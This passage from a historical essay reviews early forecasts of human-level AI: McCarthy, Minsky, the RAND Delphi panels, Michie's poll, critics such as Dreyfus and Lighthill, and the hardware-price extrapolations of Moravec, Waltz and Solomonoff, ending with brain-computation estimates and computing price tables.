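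McCarthy's expectations seem to have changed a great deal. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and he thought it would take "five to 500 years".

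McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years runs from 1982 to 2477, so he was mainly declining to give a date. He had a good reason for making it so wide. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that yield to "grind", meaning steady work and money, from problems that need insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when they wrote, after well over a century of work.

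### The article in *Life*

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

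If Minsky said this, he predicted an intelligence explosion between 1973 and 1979, giving the shortest lead time of any prominent researcher of the period. But he wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out, and in an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had made up the quotation. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at the Stanford Research Institute, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but that the team had been changing computers and never demonstrated anything for him.

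The article also contains easily checked mistakes. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices, but the historian Daniel Crevier noted that the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

The "three to eight years" quote is too doubtful to cite as Minsky's forecast, because he firmly denied it and the reporter was careless. It also fits poorly with the statement he had signed in 1967, three years earlier, which allowed a whole generation. That statement was not cautious either, so the denial does not make him a cautious forecaster. In the 1997 interview, Minsky recalled that he had believed in "realism" at the time, and he cited McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four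 hundred years. He may have been remembering a later opinion, since the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him using this line is from 1981.

Darrach also wrote that other researchers found Minsky's timetable a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, which would put human-level AI in about 1985. The remark is hardly better evidence than the quotation, since both come from the same reporter and the researchers are anonymous. Two surveys from those years show what a wider group expected.

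### The RAND panels of 1963 and 1964

The RAND Corporation had developed the Delphi survey to collect expert judgement without the distortions of a meeting, where people defer to authority or refuse to back down in public. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) applied the method to the next fifty years in six fields, including automation and scientific breakthroughs. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half worked for RAND or advised it. The rest included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the mathematician Richard Hamming. None of the 31 outsiders who agreed to let RAND print their names was known for writing AI programs, so the survey reflects informed opinion more than the opinion of AI researchers.

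Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, members suggested possible developments. In the second, they estimated how likely each one was to happen in each of a series of time periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave it an even chance of having happened. They then told the panel where most answers lay, asked those who disagreed for their reasons, and passed these on in the next round. The table gives the final results for machine intelligence and for links to the brain. The last column shows the range of years that contained the middle half of the answers.

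| Development | Panel | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 |
| The same link | Scientific breakthroughs | 2020 | 1990 to never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Scientific breakthroughs | 2600 | 1997 to never |

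The 1990 date was for a machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test, a narrower event than superhuman intelligence, even though few people score that high. The panel had begun with a broader event, that computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". When Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the IQ test, the median became 1995. It became 1990 after they added that to "comprehend" the test meant only to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams.

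Gordon and Helmer presented these changes as removing an ambiguity, but the changes also made the event much easier to achieve. The science panel, which also considered the original wording, agreed that machines would not become the most significant intelligence on earth for several decades, if ever. The survey therefore contains a fairly confident date for a machine that does well in an examination, although its panelists were barely willing to date anything like the Singularity.

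The growing agreement on the IQ machine is also less impressive than it looks because the panel kept changing. Ten people answered the automation panel's first questionnaire and nineteen answered its last, but only about 15 per cent of its members answered all four. One respondent complained that the method diluted experts' opinions with those of guessers. Gordon and Helmer conceded that the respondents were not equally competent on every question and warned readers not to rely too heavily on the predictions.

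Gordon and Helmer found that the year by which respondents felt 90 per cent confident a development would occur was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. If this held for the IQ machine, the panel's 90 per cent year would have been about 2011.

The two panels agreed on almost nothing about the brain link except that it was conceivable. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that anyone had proposed it. The development in the last row of the table is the closest to what happens to Norman in "Bookworm, Run!", who remembers things he has never learned. Only about a quarter of the science panel expected it by 1997, and half put it in 2600 or later.

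Time's *The Futurists*, an essay of the period on professional forecasters, calls extrapolation their basic tool. The Delphi method is a way to forecast without it. Gordon and Helmer wrote that trends usually serve well for five or ten years ahead, but that beyond this forecasters have to rely more and more on intuition, which they should at least collect systematically. Their date of 1990 is therefore a group's guess, better documented than Good's but not based on any measured trend.

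### Michie's poll of computer scientists

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, asked people closer to the subject. In 1972 he polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in the field or near it. He wanted to know when computing systems would show intelligence "at adult human level". In the results that Muehlhauser gives, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

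The largest group therefore expected to wait until after 2022. The median answer must have fallen between 1992 and 2022, and was about 2014 if the answers in that range were spread evenly. Michie seems not to have asked how confident people were, so an answer of "50 years" could have been anything from a firm expectation to a loose guess.

Michie's poll is the best evidence that the famous forecasts were not typical. Of the dated predictions that Armstrong and colleagues analyse, over a third put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead. Citing only Michie's poll as evidence, they suggest that experts who choose to publish a date may differ from the rest of their field. One obvious explanation is that someone who expects a great event in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects nothing for sixty. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did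 not discuss the timing of human-level AI.

In 1973 Oscar Firschein and colleagues reprinted Michie's results in a study of the likely effects of AI on society. For their own forecasts, they surveyed AI specialists using the Delphi method, about particular products instead of human-level intelligence. The specialists estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on the market. These forecasts are more modest and easier to check, because people can agree on whether a product is on sale. But they give no date for a machine that can do everything, and every product on the list could exist without one.

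Muehlhauser knew of no later expert survey on human-level AI until 2005, so there is no comparable measure of opinion for the late 1970s and the 1980s. The limited evidence suggests that researchers were cautious. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that when he first visited the MIT laboratory in 1974, AI seemed to be growing explosively. When he joined it a few years later, the problems were "looking more difficult", because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks.

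The boom of the early 1980s was mostly in expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist uses in one narrow job. One that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Older researchers were uneasy about the enthusiasm. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter", and he wanted the field to discipline itself before that happened.

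### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early criticism of the optimists. RAND, where his brother Stuart worked, hired him to evaluate its AI research. According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon led this research, and Dreyfus found it to be on completely the wrong track. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), he argued that early successes led researchers to think any intelligent performance could be programmed only because they also believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. Without that belief, a program that proves simple theorems is no evidence that a program could hold a conversation.

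Dreyfus named three things people do that he thought digital programs could not do. He called the first "fringe consciousness", as when a good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising without having examined every move elsewhere. The second is telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. The third is tolerating ambiguity. People understand "he went to the bank" from the situation, without first listing every meaning of "bank" and eliminating the wrong ones.

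He then sorted intelligent activities into four kinds. Machines could handle rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal problems with few possibilities, but not complex formal problems, such as playing good chess, or informal ones, such as understanding everyday language. Since all the successes came from the easy kinds, further success there would not show how close researchers were to solving the others. Dreyfus compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the Moon. In 1982 a writer in *Fortune* called the mistake the "first-step fallacy" and said it was common in AI.

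This is a strong argument against the early dates because it holds even if human-level AI is possible. The climber makes steady progress toward the Moon until the tree ends, but the rate of climbing can't be used to predict an arrival time. A forecaster who extrapolates has to show that the method that produced the last ten steps can produce the next thousand. STUDENT's method could not be extended in that way. The program always read "times" as multiplication, and it needed a different way of reading that more rules of the same sort would not provide.

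Dreyfus also claimed that significant progress on the harder kinds of activity must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. His critics concentrated on this larger claim. Papert, at MIT, objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Papert also wanted to defend Simon against what he considered defamatory charges. Some colleagues told him not to bother, saying that other people really had made false claims about AI.

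Papert was right that Dreyfus had not shown machine intelligence to be impossible, and the example of chess soon supported him. He had called Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess a muddle, and in 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. But the objection does not justify the forecasts, because something is not likely to happen within twenty years just because nobody has shown it to be impossible.

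Later assessments have mostly favoured Dreyfus. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor, but after reading it he judged its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant a digital computer running the kind of program researchers were writing at the time. This reading is generous, because Dreyfus asked for a different sort of computer, not just a different sort of program, and readers in 1965 could hardly have guessed the narrower meaning. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the experts at Dartmouth should, by any sensible standard, have predicted the future of AI better than a philosopher with no background in computing, but did much worse.

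### Shannon, Taube and Lighthill

Claude Shannon was an insider, one of the four organisers of the Dartmouth workshop. In the 1961 discussion where Minsky offered his bets, Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly. But he added that the imitation might be very slow, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do.

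Shannon then asked whether the existing type of computer was suitable. Computers had precise wiring, and one wrong connection could ruin a calculation, whereas the brain's connections seemed partly random and it kept working when many of its parts failed. A computer did one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's neurons were active together. He suspected that recognising patterns or translating languages well would take a machine whose individual components had no simple, describable job and did something recognisable only in large groups. Such a machine might be "very difficult for humans to invent".

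He expected the hardware within a decade, but only if someone solved this design problem. Two years later he wrote that machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was a long way off, if it ever came. One of the field's founders therefore doubted the optimists' timetable at the height of their optimism, for reasons that other forecasters could have read.

The librarian Mortimer Taube made a weaker argument in a 1961 book, claiming that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem states that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. As Muehlhauser points out, Taube never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains. Armstrong and colleagues find that the philosopher John Lucas, in a similar argument, tacitly assumed that a real computer program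 behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything it could prove, although neither programs nor people do.

Taube's other main argument was that translation needs intuition, because the words of two languages do not match one to one. He was right about the words, and machine translation was poor at the time. But apart from another appeal to Gödel, he gave little reason to think that a computer could never have anything like intuition. He also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, even though he admitted that some programs had learned to play games.

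The British mathematician James Lighthill had more influence than any of these critics. In 1973 he published a survey of AI for the council that funded British science. He approved of work on industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets bigger. A chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn. A program that tries everything has to consider about 730 million sequences to look six moves ahead, counting both sides, and about 660 billion to look eight moves ahead. Methods that worked on a toy problem could therefore be useless on a real one, however fast the computer was.

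Lighthill also reported that respected scientists had told him in letters that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He quoted the letters as examples of exaggeration. They suggest that Good's deadline of the end of the century had some support among specialists, although Lighthill did not say how many wrote such letters.

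McCarthy and Michie answered Lighthill in a televised debate that summer. McCarthy said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of AI consisted of looking for ways around it. He was right that the field had not overlooked this basic problem. But Lighthill's complaint was that researchers had found no general way around it after almost twenty years, which was also true. The British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

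### What neural networks have answered

Most of these objections were about programs whose rules are written by people. Current AI systems are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting billions of numerical connections to improve their outputs, and no one programs in the meaning of a word like "times". Their results have completely refuted some of the objections and confirmed others in an unexpected way.

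Both of Taube's objections have failed. Neural networks translate well between languages that do not match word for word, and Gödel's theorem has not prevented this. They have also done the three things that Dreyfus thought digital programs left out. Language models use context to interpret ambiguous sentences. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game with far more possibilities than chess, partly because one of its networks picked out a few promising moves before any detailed search began. This selection is close to fringe consciousness and is also a way around Lighthill's explosion. Networks that recognise the same face from different angles and in different light have learned to tell the essential from the accidental, at least for faces.

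All these systems run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about the need for a different sort of machine, though he was right that the methods of 1965 would not produce them. Shannon came closest to describing what did. In a neural network, engineers don't assign jobs to individual connections, large numbers of units work together, and the network usually still works if a few fail. As he expected, people found such a design very difficult to invent directly, and they got it by training instead. He may have been wrong to expect the change in the wiring. Modern chips have more parallel wiring than an IBM 704, but it is just as precise, and the brain-like organisation is in the software.

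None of this weakens the objection to predicting when AI would arrive from the progress of its first programs. The systems that succeeded did not develop from the Logic Theorist or STUDENT, so no one could have used those programs' progress to predict when the later systems would appear. The closest ancestors of today's neural networks in the 1960s were machines such as the perceptron, which Good had some hope for. The optimists who pointed to checkers and algebra were right that machines could go much further, but they were following the wrong line of research.

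### Where the early dates stood

The two surveys allow a rough comparison with the individual forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair to Simon and to Good's first guess, because RAND collected its answers a few years later.

| Forecast | Date | Closest survey result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1958 and 1962: a useful artificial brain, then an explosion | 1978 | Three-quarters of RAND's automation panel put the IQ machine in 1984 or later | Earlier than most |
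| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any work | 1980 | The same | Earlier than most |
| Vinge, 1966: a chimpanzee with a brain link, in a story | 1984 | Three-quarters put a link for people in 1985 or later (automation) or 1990 or later (science) | Slightly early |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1992 to 1997 | 27 per cent of Michie's computer scientists said by 1992 | Optimistic but within the range |
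| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | The same, for human-level AI only | Optimistic but within the range |
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence, then incalculable powers | 1973 to 1978 | The same | Far too early for most |

Good's 1965 prediction, that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not by the end of 2000, is the hardest to compare with the others. Three-quarters of the automation panel gave the IQ machine at least an even chance by that year, so his date was ordinary for a machine that answers test questions. It was much earlier than either panel would suggest for a machine that surpasses every human intellect. He would have replied that the second machine would soon follow the first. Anyone who agreed could hold an ordinary view about human-level AI and an extraordinary one about what came next, but neither RAND nor Michie asked whether the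 one would soon lead to the other.

The Air Force estimate that Licklider used, which put serious machine thinking no earlier than 1980, also falls well within the range. The table leaves out von Foerster's date of 2026 because neither survey included a question about infinite growth. RAND's population panel did expect growth to slow, and its median forecast of 5.1 billion people in 2000 was a billion too low.

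By the mid-1970s, hardly any AI researchers were publishing dates for human-level machines. Muehlhauser reports that a search for individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992 turned up only three, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three forecasts were based on the growing power of computers rather than the progress of programs.

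## Dates from the falling price of computing

Nobody had a unit for the progress of programs, but anyone could look up the price of a computer. From the mid-1970s a few researchers used prices to date human-level AI. They estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, plotted how much computing a dollar had bought in past years, and extended the curve to the year when a machine with the brain's capacity would become affordable. Suppose a brain performs B operations a second, a dollar now buys P operations a second, and P doubles every T years. Someone with M dollars to spend then has to wait

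T × log₂(B / PM) years.

The logarithm reduces the effect of large mistakes. If B is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 3.3 doublings, which is five years when T is 18 months. A mistake in T is worse because it lengthens or shortens the whole predicted wait in proportion. Only P and T come from price records, so the forecaster has to estimate B and choose M.

### A million PDP-10s

Hans Moravec took up the method as a graduate student at Stanford, where his program for steering a vehicle by television camera needed several minutes for each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) complained that his colleagues had "swept under the rug" the possibility that their computers were far too small, partly out of wishful thinking and partly for fear of losing funds. A more technical essay of the same year, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*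 (Moravec, 1976), measured the shortfall in computing power in two ways, both using the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, for comparison.

The first measurement used vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image as a million points. The visual cortex is a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. The visual system therefore performs 10,000 operations on whole images every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec divided this figure by ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He later added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so the whole brain equals roughly a million PDP-10s.

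The second measurement counted possible changes of state. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, four times Good's figure, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That gives 4 × 10^13 bits a second, against at most 10^7 for the PDP-10. The ratio is four million, which he rounded to a million.

Moravec's price curve began with a $100 transistor in 1951 and passed through $1 in 1960 and eight cents in 1965. The price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, so a dollar bought twice as much every 18 months. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and a million of them would have cost $1 billion. If prices kept falling at the same rate, that total would drop to $1 million by 1991. Moravec expected the new market for microprocessors to cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years, so that the total would reach $1 million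 by 1986 instead.

Two years later his forecast was much less optimistic. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) expected a $10 million machine with the brain's capacity by the start of the twenty-first century. On the same trend it would cost $1 million in about 2003, 17 years later than he had said in 1976. His estimate of the brain's capacity had not changed. Two of those years are the time between the forecasts, and five come from leaving out the microprocessor boom. The other ten come from a higher starting price, because he now imagined building the brain from large scientific computers for $100 billion instead of from small ones for $1 billion.

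The 1978 essay also contains a date that is not based on prices. Moravec noted that the first neurons, worms, simple vertebrates and humans were each separated by about 300 million years. For technology, he picked three points 30 years apart, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, he thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so "truly smart machines" should follow by 2010. This is an analogy rather than an extrapolation like the price curve, which applies a stated rule to a measured quantity.

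### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) uses a more careful estimate, based on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Robot vision programs do much the same job as the retina, detecting edges and movement, and need about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina makes a million detections ten times a second, so a computer must carry out a billion instructions a second to match it. *The Universal Robot*, in which Moravec restated the estimate, equates the retina with one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the 1980s, and the whole brain with ten thousand Crays, or 10^13 operations a second.

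Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the factor of ten thousand came from comparing numbers of neurons. In the 1990s he compared volumes instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate rose to 10^14. With either method, he had to assume that the rest of the brain computes as densely as the retina.

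With the lower figure, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. The section's heading, "Human equivalence in 40 years", points to about 2028, close to the date for the personal computer. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), a long attack on dating AI from the brain's computing power, has an imaginary Moravec announce strong AI for about 2010, which in the book is only a limit for expensive hardware.

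Moravec favoured the later year because he had given up hope of a large budget. In 1974 he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme that would cost a few billion dollars and produce a machine in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a budget like those of weapons laboratories, and expected the work to take about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected even that much money. At his rate, each tenfold cut in the budget adds five years, so going from $3 billion to $1,000 adds about 32 years. Raising his brain estimate from the original 10^12 to 10^13 adds five more. Together these changes move the date from 1984 to 2021, so most of the delay comes from his lower expectations of funding, and hardly any from disappointment with chips.

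He was right about funders for a long time. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at roughly a million instructions a second from the 1950s until about 1990. As prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. The same power cost a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. According to a discussion of Moravec's work hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, all the money AI researchers had spent on computers over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. A curve of power per dollar therefore did not show how much power anyone was using on the problem.

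### Waltz's forecast of 1988

David Waltz worked for Thinking Machines, a company whose Connection Machine had up to 65,536 small processors running at once. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) set the budget at $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer then on sale. That would buy five Connection Machines, able to process 1.8 × 10^13 bits a second. The brain was four million times as powerful, according to an estimate by the mathematician Jack Schwartz. The American defence research agency DARPA was aiming for a thousandfold increase in computing power in ten years. At that pace, computing power would increase by a factor of four million in 22 years, and Waltz gave the date as 2012.

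Waltz also calculated the cost of memory, which Moravec had largely left out. Schwartz had estimated the brain's capacity at 4 × 10^16 bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion in memory chips, or ten times the American national debt. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, the cost would fall to $20 million in another 30 years, so Waltz expected the complete hardware to be available in about 2017.

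He expected machine intelligence well after 2017, because the science of the mind and the software would take longer than the hardware, which would "probably prove the easiest part". He argued that programming teams work best with about five people, so nobody could write such a system by hand and it would have to learn most of what it knew. Even a well-designed machine might then need the 20 years that people take to grow up, or until 2037 if it started in 2017, and the builders would probably have to try more than once.

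Waltz's 2012 and Moravec's "before 2010" are close, but they rest on very different estimates of the brain's computing power. Schwartz's estimate, which Waltz used, is about 200,000 times Moravec's if one operation handles 32 bits. Waltz reached a similar year because he started from a cheaper type of computer and assumed that power would double every year instead of every 18 months. With Moravec's estimate of the brain, Waltz's calculation would have given about 1992.

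### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop and worked on the mathematics of learning from data, went further and tried to date what would happen after human-level AI. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out seven milestones.

| Milestone | Event | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
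| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative problems | 1 to 50 years from 1985, "much more likely" 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | The same |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in several fields | A few years after C and D |
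| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | From the equations below |

Milestone B was the bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems was drawing bright graduate students away from it. Some good attempts at milestone C had already failed. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which did well in several areas, could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

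If "a few years" means three, Milestone E falls between 1994 and 2048, or between 1995 and 2023 on the likelier timing for B. The range is wide because it is a guess that doesn't draw on any trend. An online transcription of the paper opens with a more precise-looking table, compiled by the transcriber rather than Solomonoff, that puts Milestone G between 2022 and 2076. The transcriber took "a few years" as ten and added 11 years after Milestone F, although in Solomonoff's equations F comes about halfway through those 11 years.

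### The equations and their infinity point

Solomonoff's model has two moving quantities. The size of the computer science community, people and machines together, is c. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both equal 1 at the start. A constant R gives the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists: when R is 1, a year's money at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. The equations are

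dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Solomonoff assumed that the research community grows as fast as the money can buy new machines, and that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. He thought that the price of computing halved every four years with the human community alone, so the constant of proportionality, A, is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. If the community doubles, the price halves every two years.

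To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx and multiply both sides by R. Since Rx is dc/dt, this gives

R dx/dt = Ac × dc/dt.

The right-hand side is the rate at which Ac²/2 grows, so Rx and Ac²/2 always increase by the same amount. Both c and x start at 1, and therefore

Rx − R = A(c² − 1)/2.

Replacing Rx with dc/dt once more leaves an equation for c alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

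With no spending, c stays at 1, but any positive R makes it grow, and the c² term soon dominates. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to c, so c follows the same hyperbola as von Foerster's. Once c is large, it reaches infinity in about 2/(Ac), or 11.5/c, years.

The exact time from the start to the infinity point is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. The three values Solomonoff printed are all slightly too high.

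| R | Printed time (years) | Exact time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Each is off by about a tenth of a year, perhaps because he solved the equation numerically in steps, but the error is harmless. The budget matters surprisingly little. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the date of infinity by only 17 years, because a project with less money can wait for prices to fall.

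To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He treated ten thousand such machines as equal to the computer science community, so they would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved ten times in 40 years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1, and the infinity point would come 11 years later, in 2036.

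Solomonoff did not believe that the predicted infinity would occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and that he would settle for a growth factor of 100. But the equation reaches 100 only six weeks before it reaches infinity, when the price of computing would have to halve every two weeks. No chip factory could be designed, built and replaced that fast. A factor of ten is easier to defend because prices would be halving about every five months, and c reaches it near the end of 2034. The date therefore depends little on where the equation fails.

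The predicted date depends heavily on the annual budget, which Solomonoff set very low. A project with $100 million a year could have started at R = 0.1 in about 2012 and reached infinity in 2023, while one with $1 billion a year could have started in 1998 and reached infinity in 2009. These dates hold only if somebody already has the program for a Milestone E machine.

Combining the two halves of the paper shows that a 54-year delay in the theory would delay the infinity point by only 18 years. If the theory had come almost at once and the first human-level machine had appeared in 1994, the machine would have cost about $2 million. At that price, $10 million a year would have bought very few copies, and the infinity point would not have arrived until 2032. If the theory instead takes the full 50 years and Milestone E comes in 2048, a brain's worth of hardware will cost less than $200 by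 then. The project could buy enough hardware in its first year to match the whole community several times over, and infinity would follow in about 2050. The change is more abrupt when the theory comes later because the project can buy more hardware at the start.

In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff admitted that his price for brain-equivalent hardware might be three to ten times too low. If the price halves every four years, correcting this adds 6 to 13 years. He thought he had also overestimated the number of machines by at least as much, since the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate scientists.

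The assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers is harder to defend. The industry that made computers cheaper had grown for decades, but prices had not fallen proportionally faster. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers and that this number had been rising for years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that maintaining the usual doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Under Solomonoff's second equation, that increase should have shortened the doubling time to a few weeks.

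Accounting for this objection delays the infinity but does not remove it. An eighteenfold increase in the workforce is about four doublings, spread over some twenty doublings in the chips, so each doubling of x makes further progress about 15 per cent harder. With that change, the second equation gives between 14 and 15 years instead of Solomonoff's 11. The infinity disappears only if each doubling of x makes progress at least twice as hard.

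### How much computing a brain does

The estimates of the brain's power in these forecasts cover almost eight powers of ten.

| Estimate | Method | Capacity per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 operations |
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons switching on and off | 4 × 10^13 bits |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 operations |
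| Waltz, 1988, from Schwartz | Schwartz's estimate | 7 × 10^19 bits |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 operations |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals at every synapse | 10^17 operations |

Solomonoff's own figure is missing because he gave only a price, $10 million in 1985. That bought somewhat less than one Cray 2, a computer Moravec considered equal to a single retina. Even if a parallel machine gave 20 times as much computing power for the money, as Waltz claimed for his company's product, Solomonoff's estimate of the brain's computing power was hundreds of times smaller than Moravec's. Yet both men expected a computer equal to a brain to cost about $10,000 in the mid-2020s, because Moravec also assumed faster progress.

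Bostrom showed that the predicted date depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got about 10^17 operations a second. He regarded this as close to an upper limit, because neurons often fire together and repeat one another. Using Moravec's estimate of 10^14, he calculated that the fastest supercomputers would match the brain between 2004 and 2008. Using 10^17 moved the date to between 2015 and 2024.

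Moravec had some independent support for the lower number. His 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* cites Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the power Moravec assigned to a brain. The comparison supports his estimate only if Kasparov could effectively use about a thirtieth of his brain's capacity for chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, and if it were a hundred times smaller, the same match would imply a brain a hundred times more powerful. Bostrom's argument is better. Edge detection has been evolving for longer than abstract thought, so the retina should use its capacity more efficiently than the cortex, and scaling up from the retina should not underestimate the brain's computing power.

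How much computing power it takes to match the brain is still an open question. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the available methods for estimating it and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough, but he allowed up to a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 10^21.

### The measured price since 1985

Forecasters also disagreed about how fast the price of computing was falling. A thousandfold improvement takes 10 years on Waltz's assumption for processors, 15 on Moravec's and 40 on Solomonoff's. Moravec's later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* gives doubling times for power per dollar of two years before the 1980s, 18 months during the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. Bostrom warned that "Moore's law" had come to mean any of these rates, and doubted that it could support a forecast more than about 15 years ahead.

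The next table gives some landmarks. The prices are approximate for the Cray and list prices for the graphics cards, without adjustment for inflation.

| Year | Machine | Price | Operations per second | Operations per second for a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Cray 2 | About $15 million | 10^9 | About 70 |
| 2004 | Cluster of 1,100 Macintosh G5 computers | About $6 million | 10^13 | 1.7 million |
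| 2016 | Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card | $599 | 8.9 × 10^12 | 15 billion |
| 2025 | Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | $1,999 | 1.05 × 10^14 | 52 billion |

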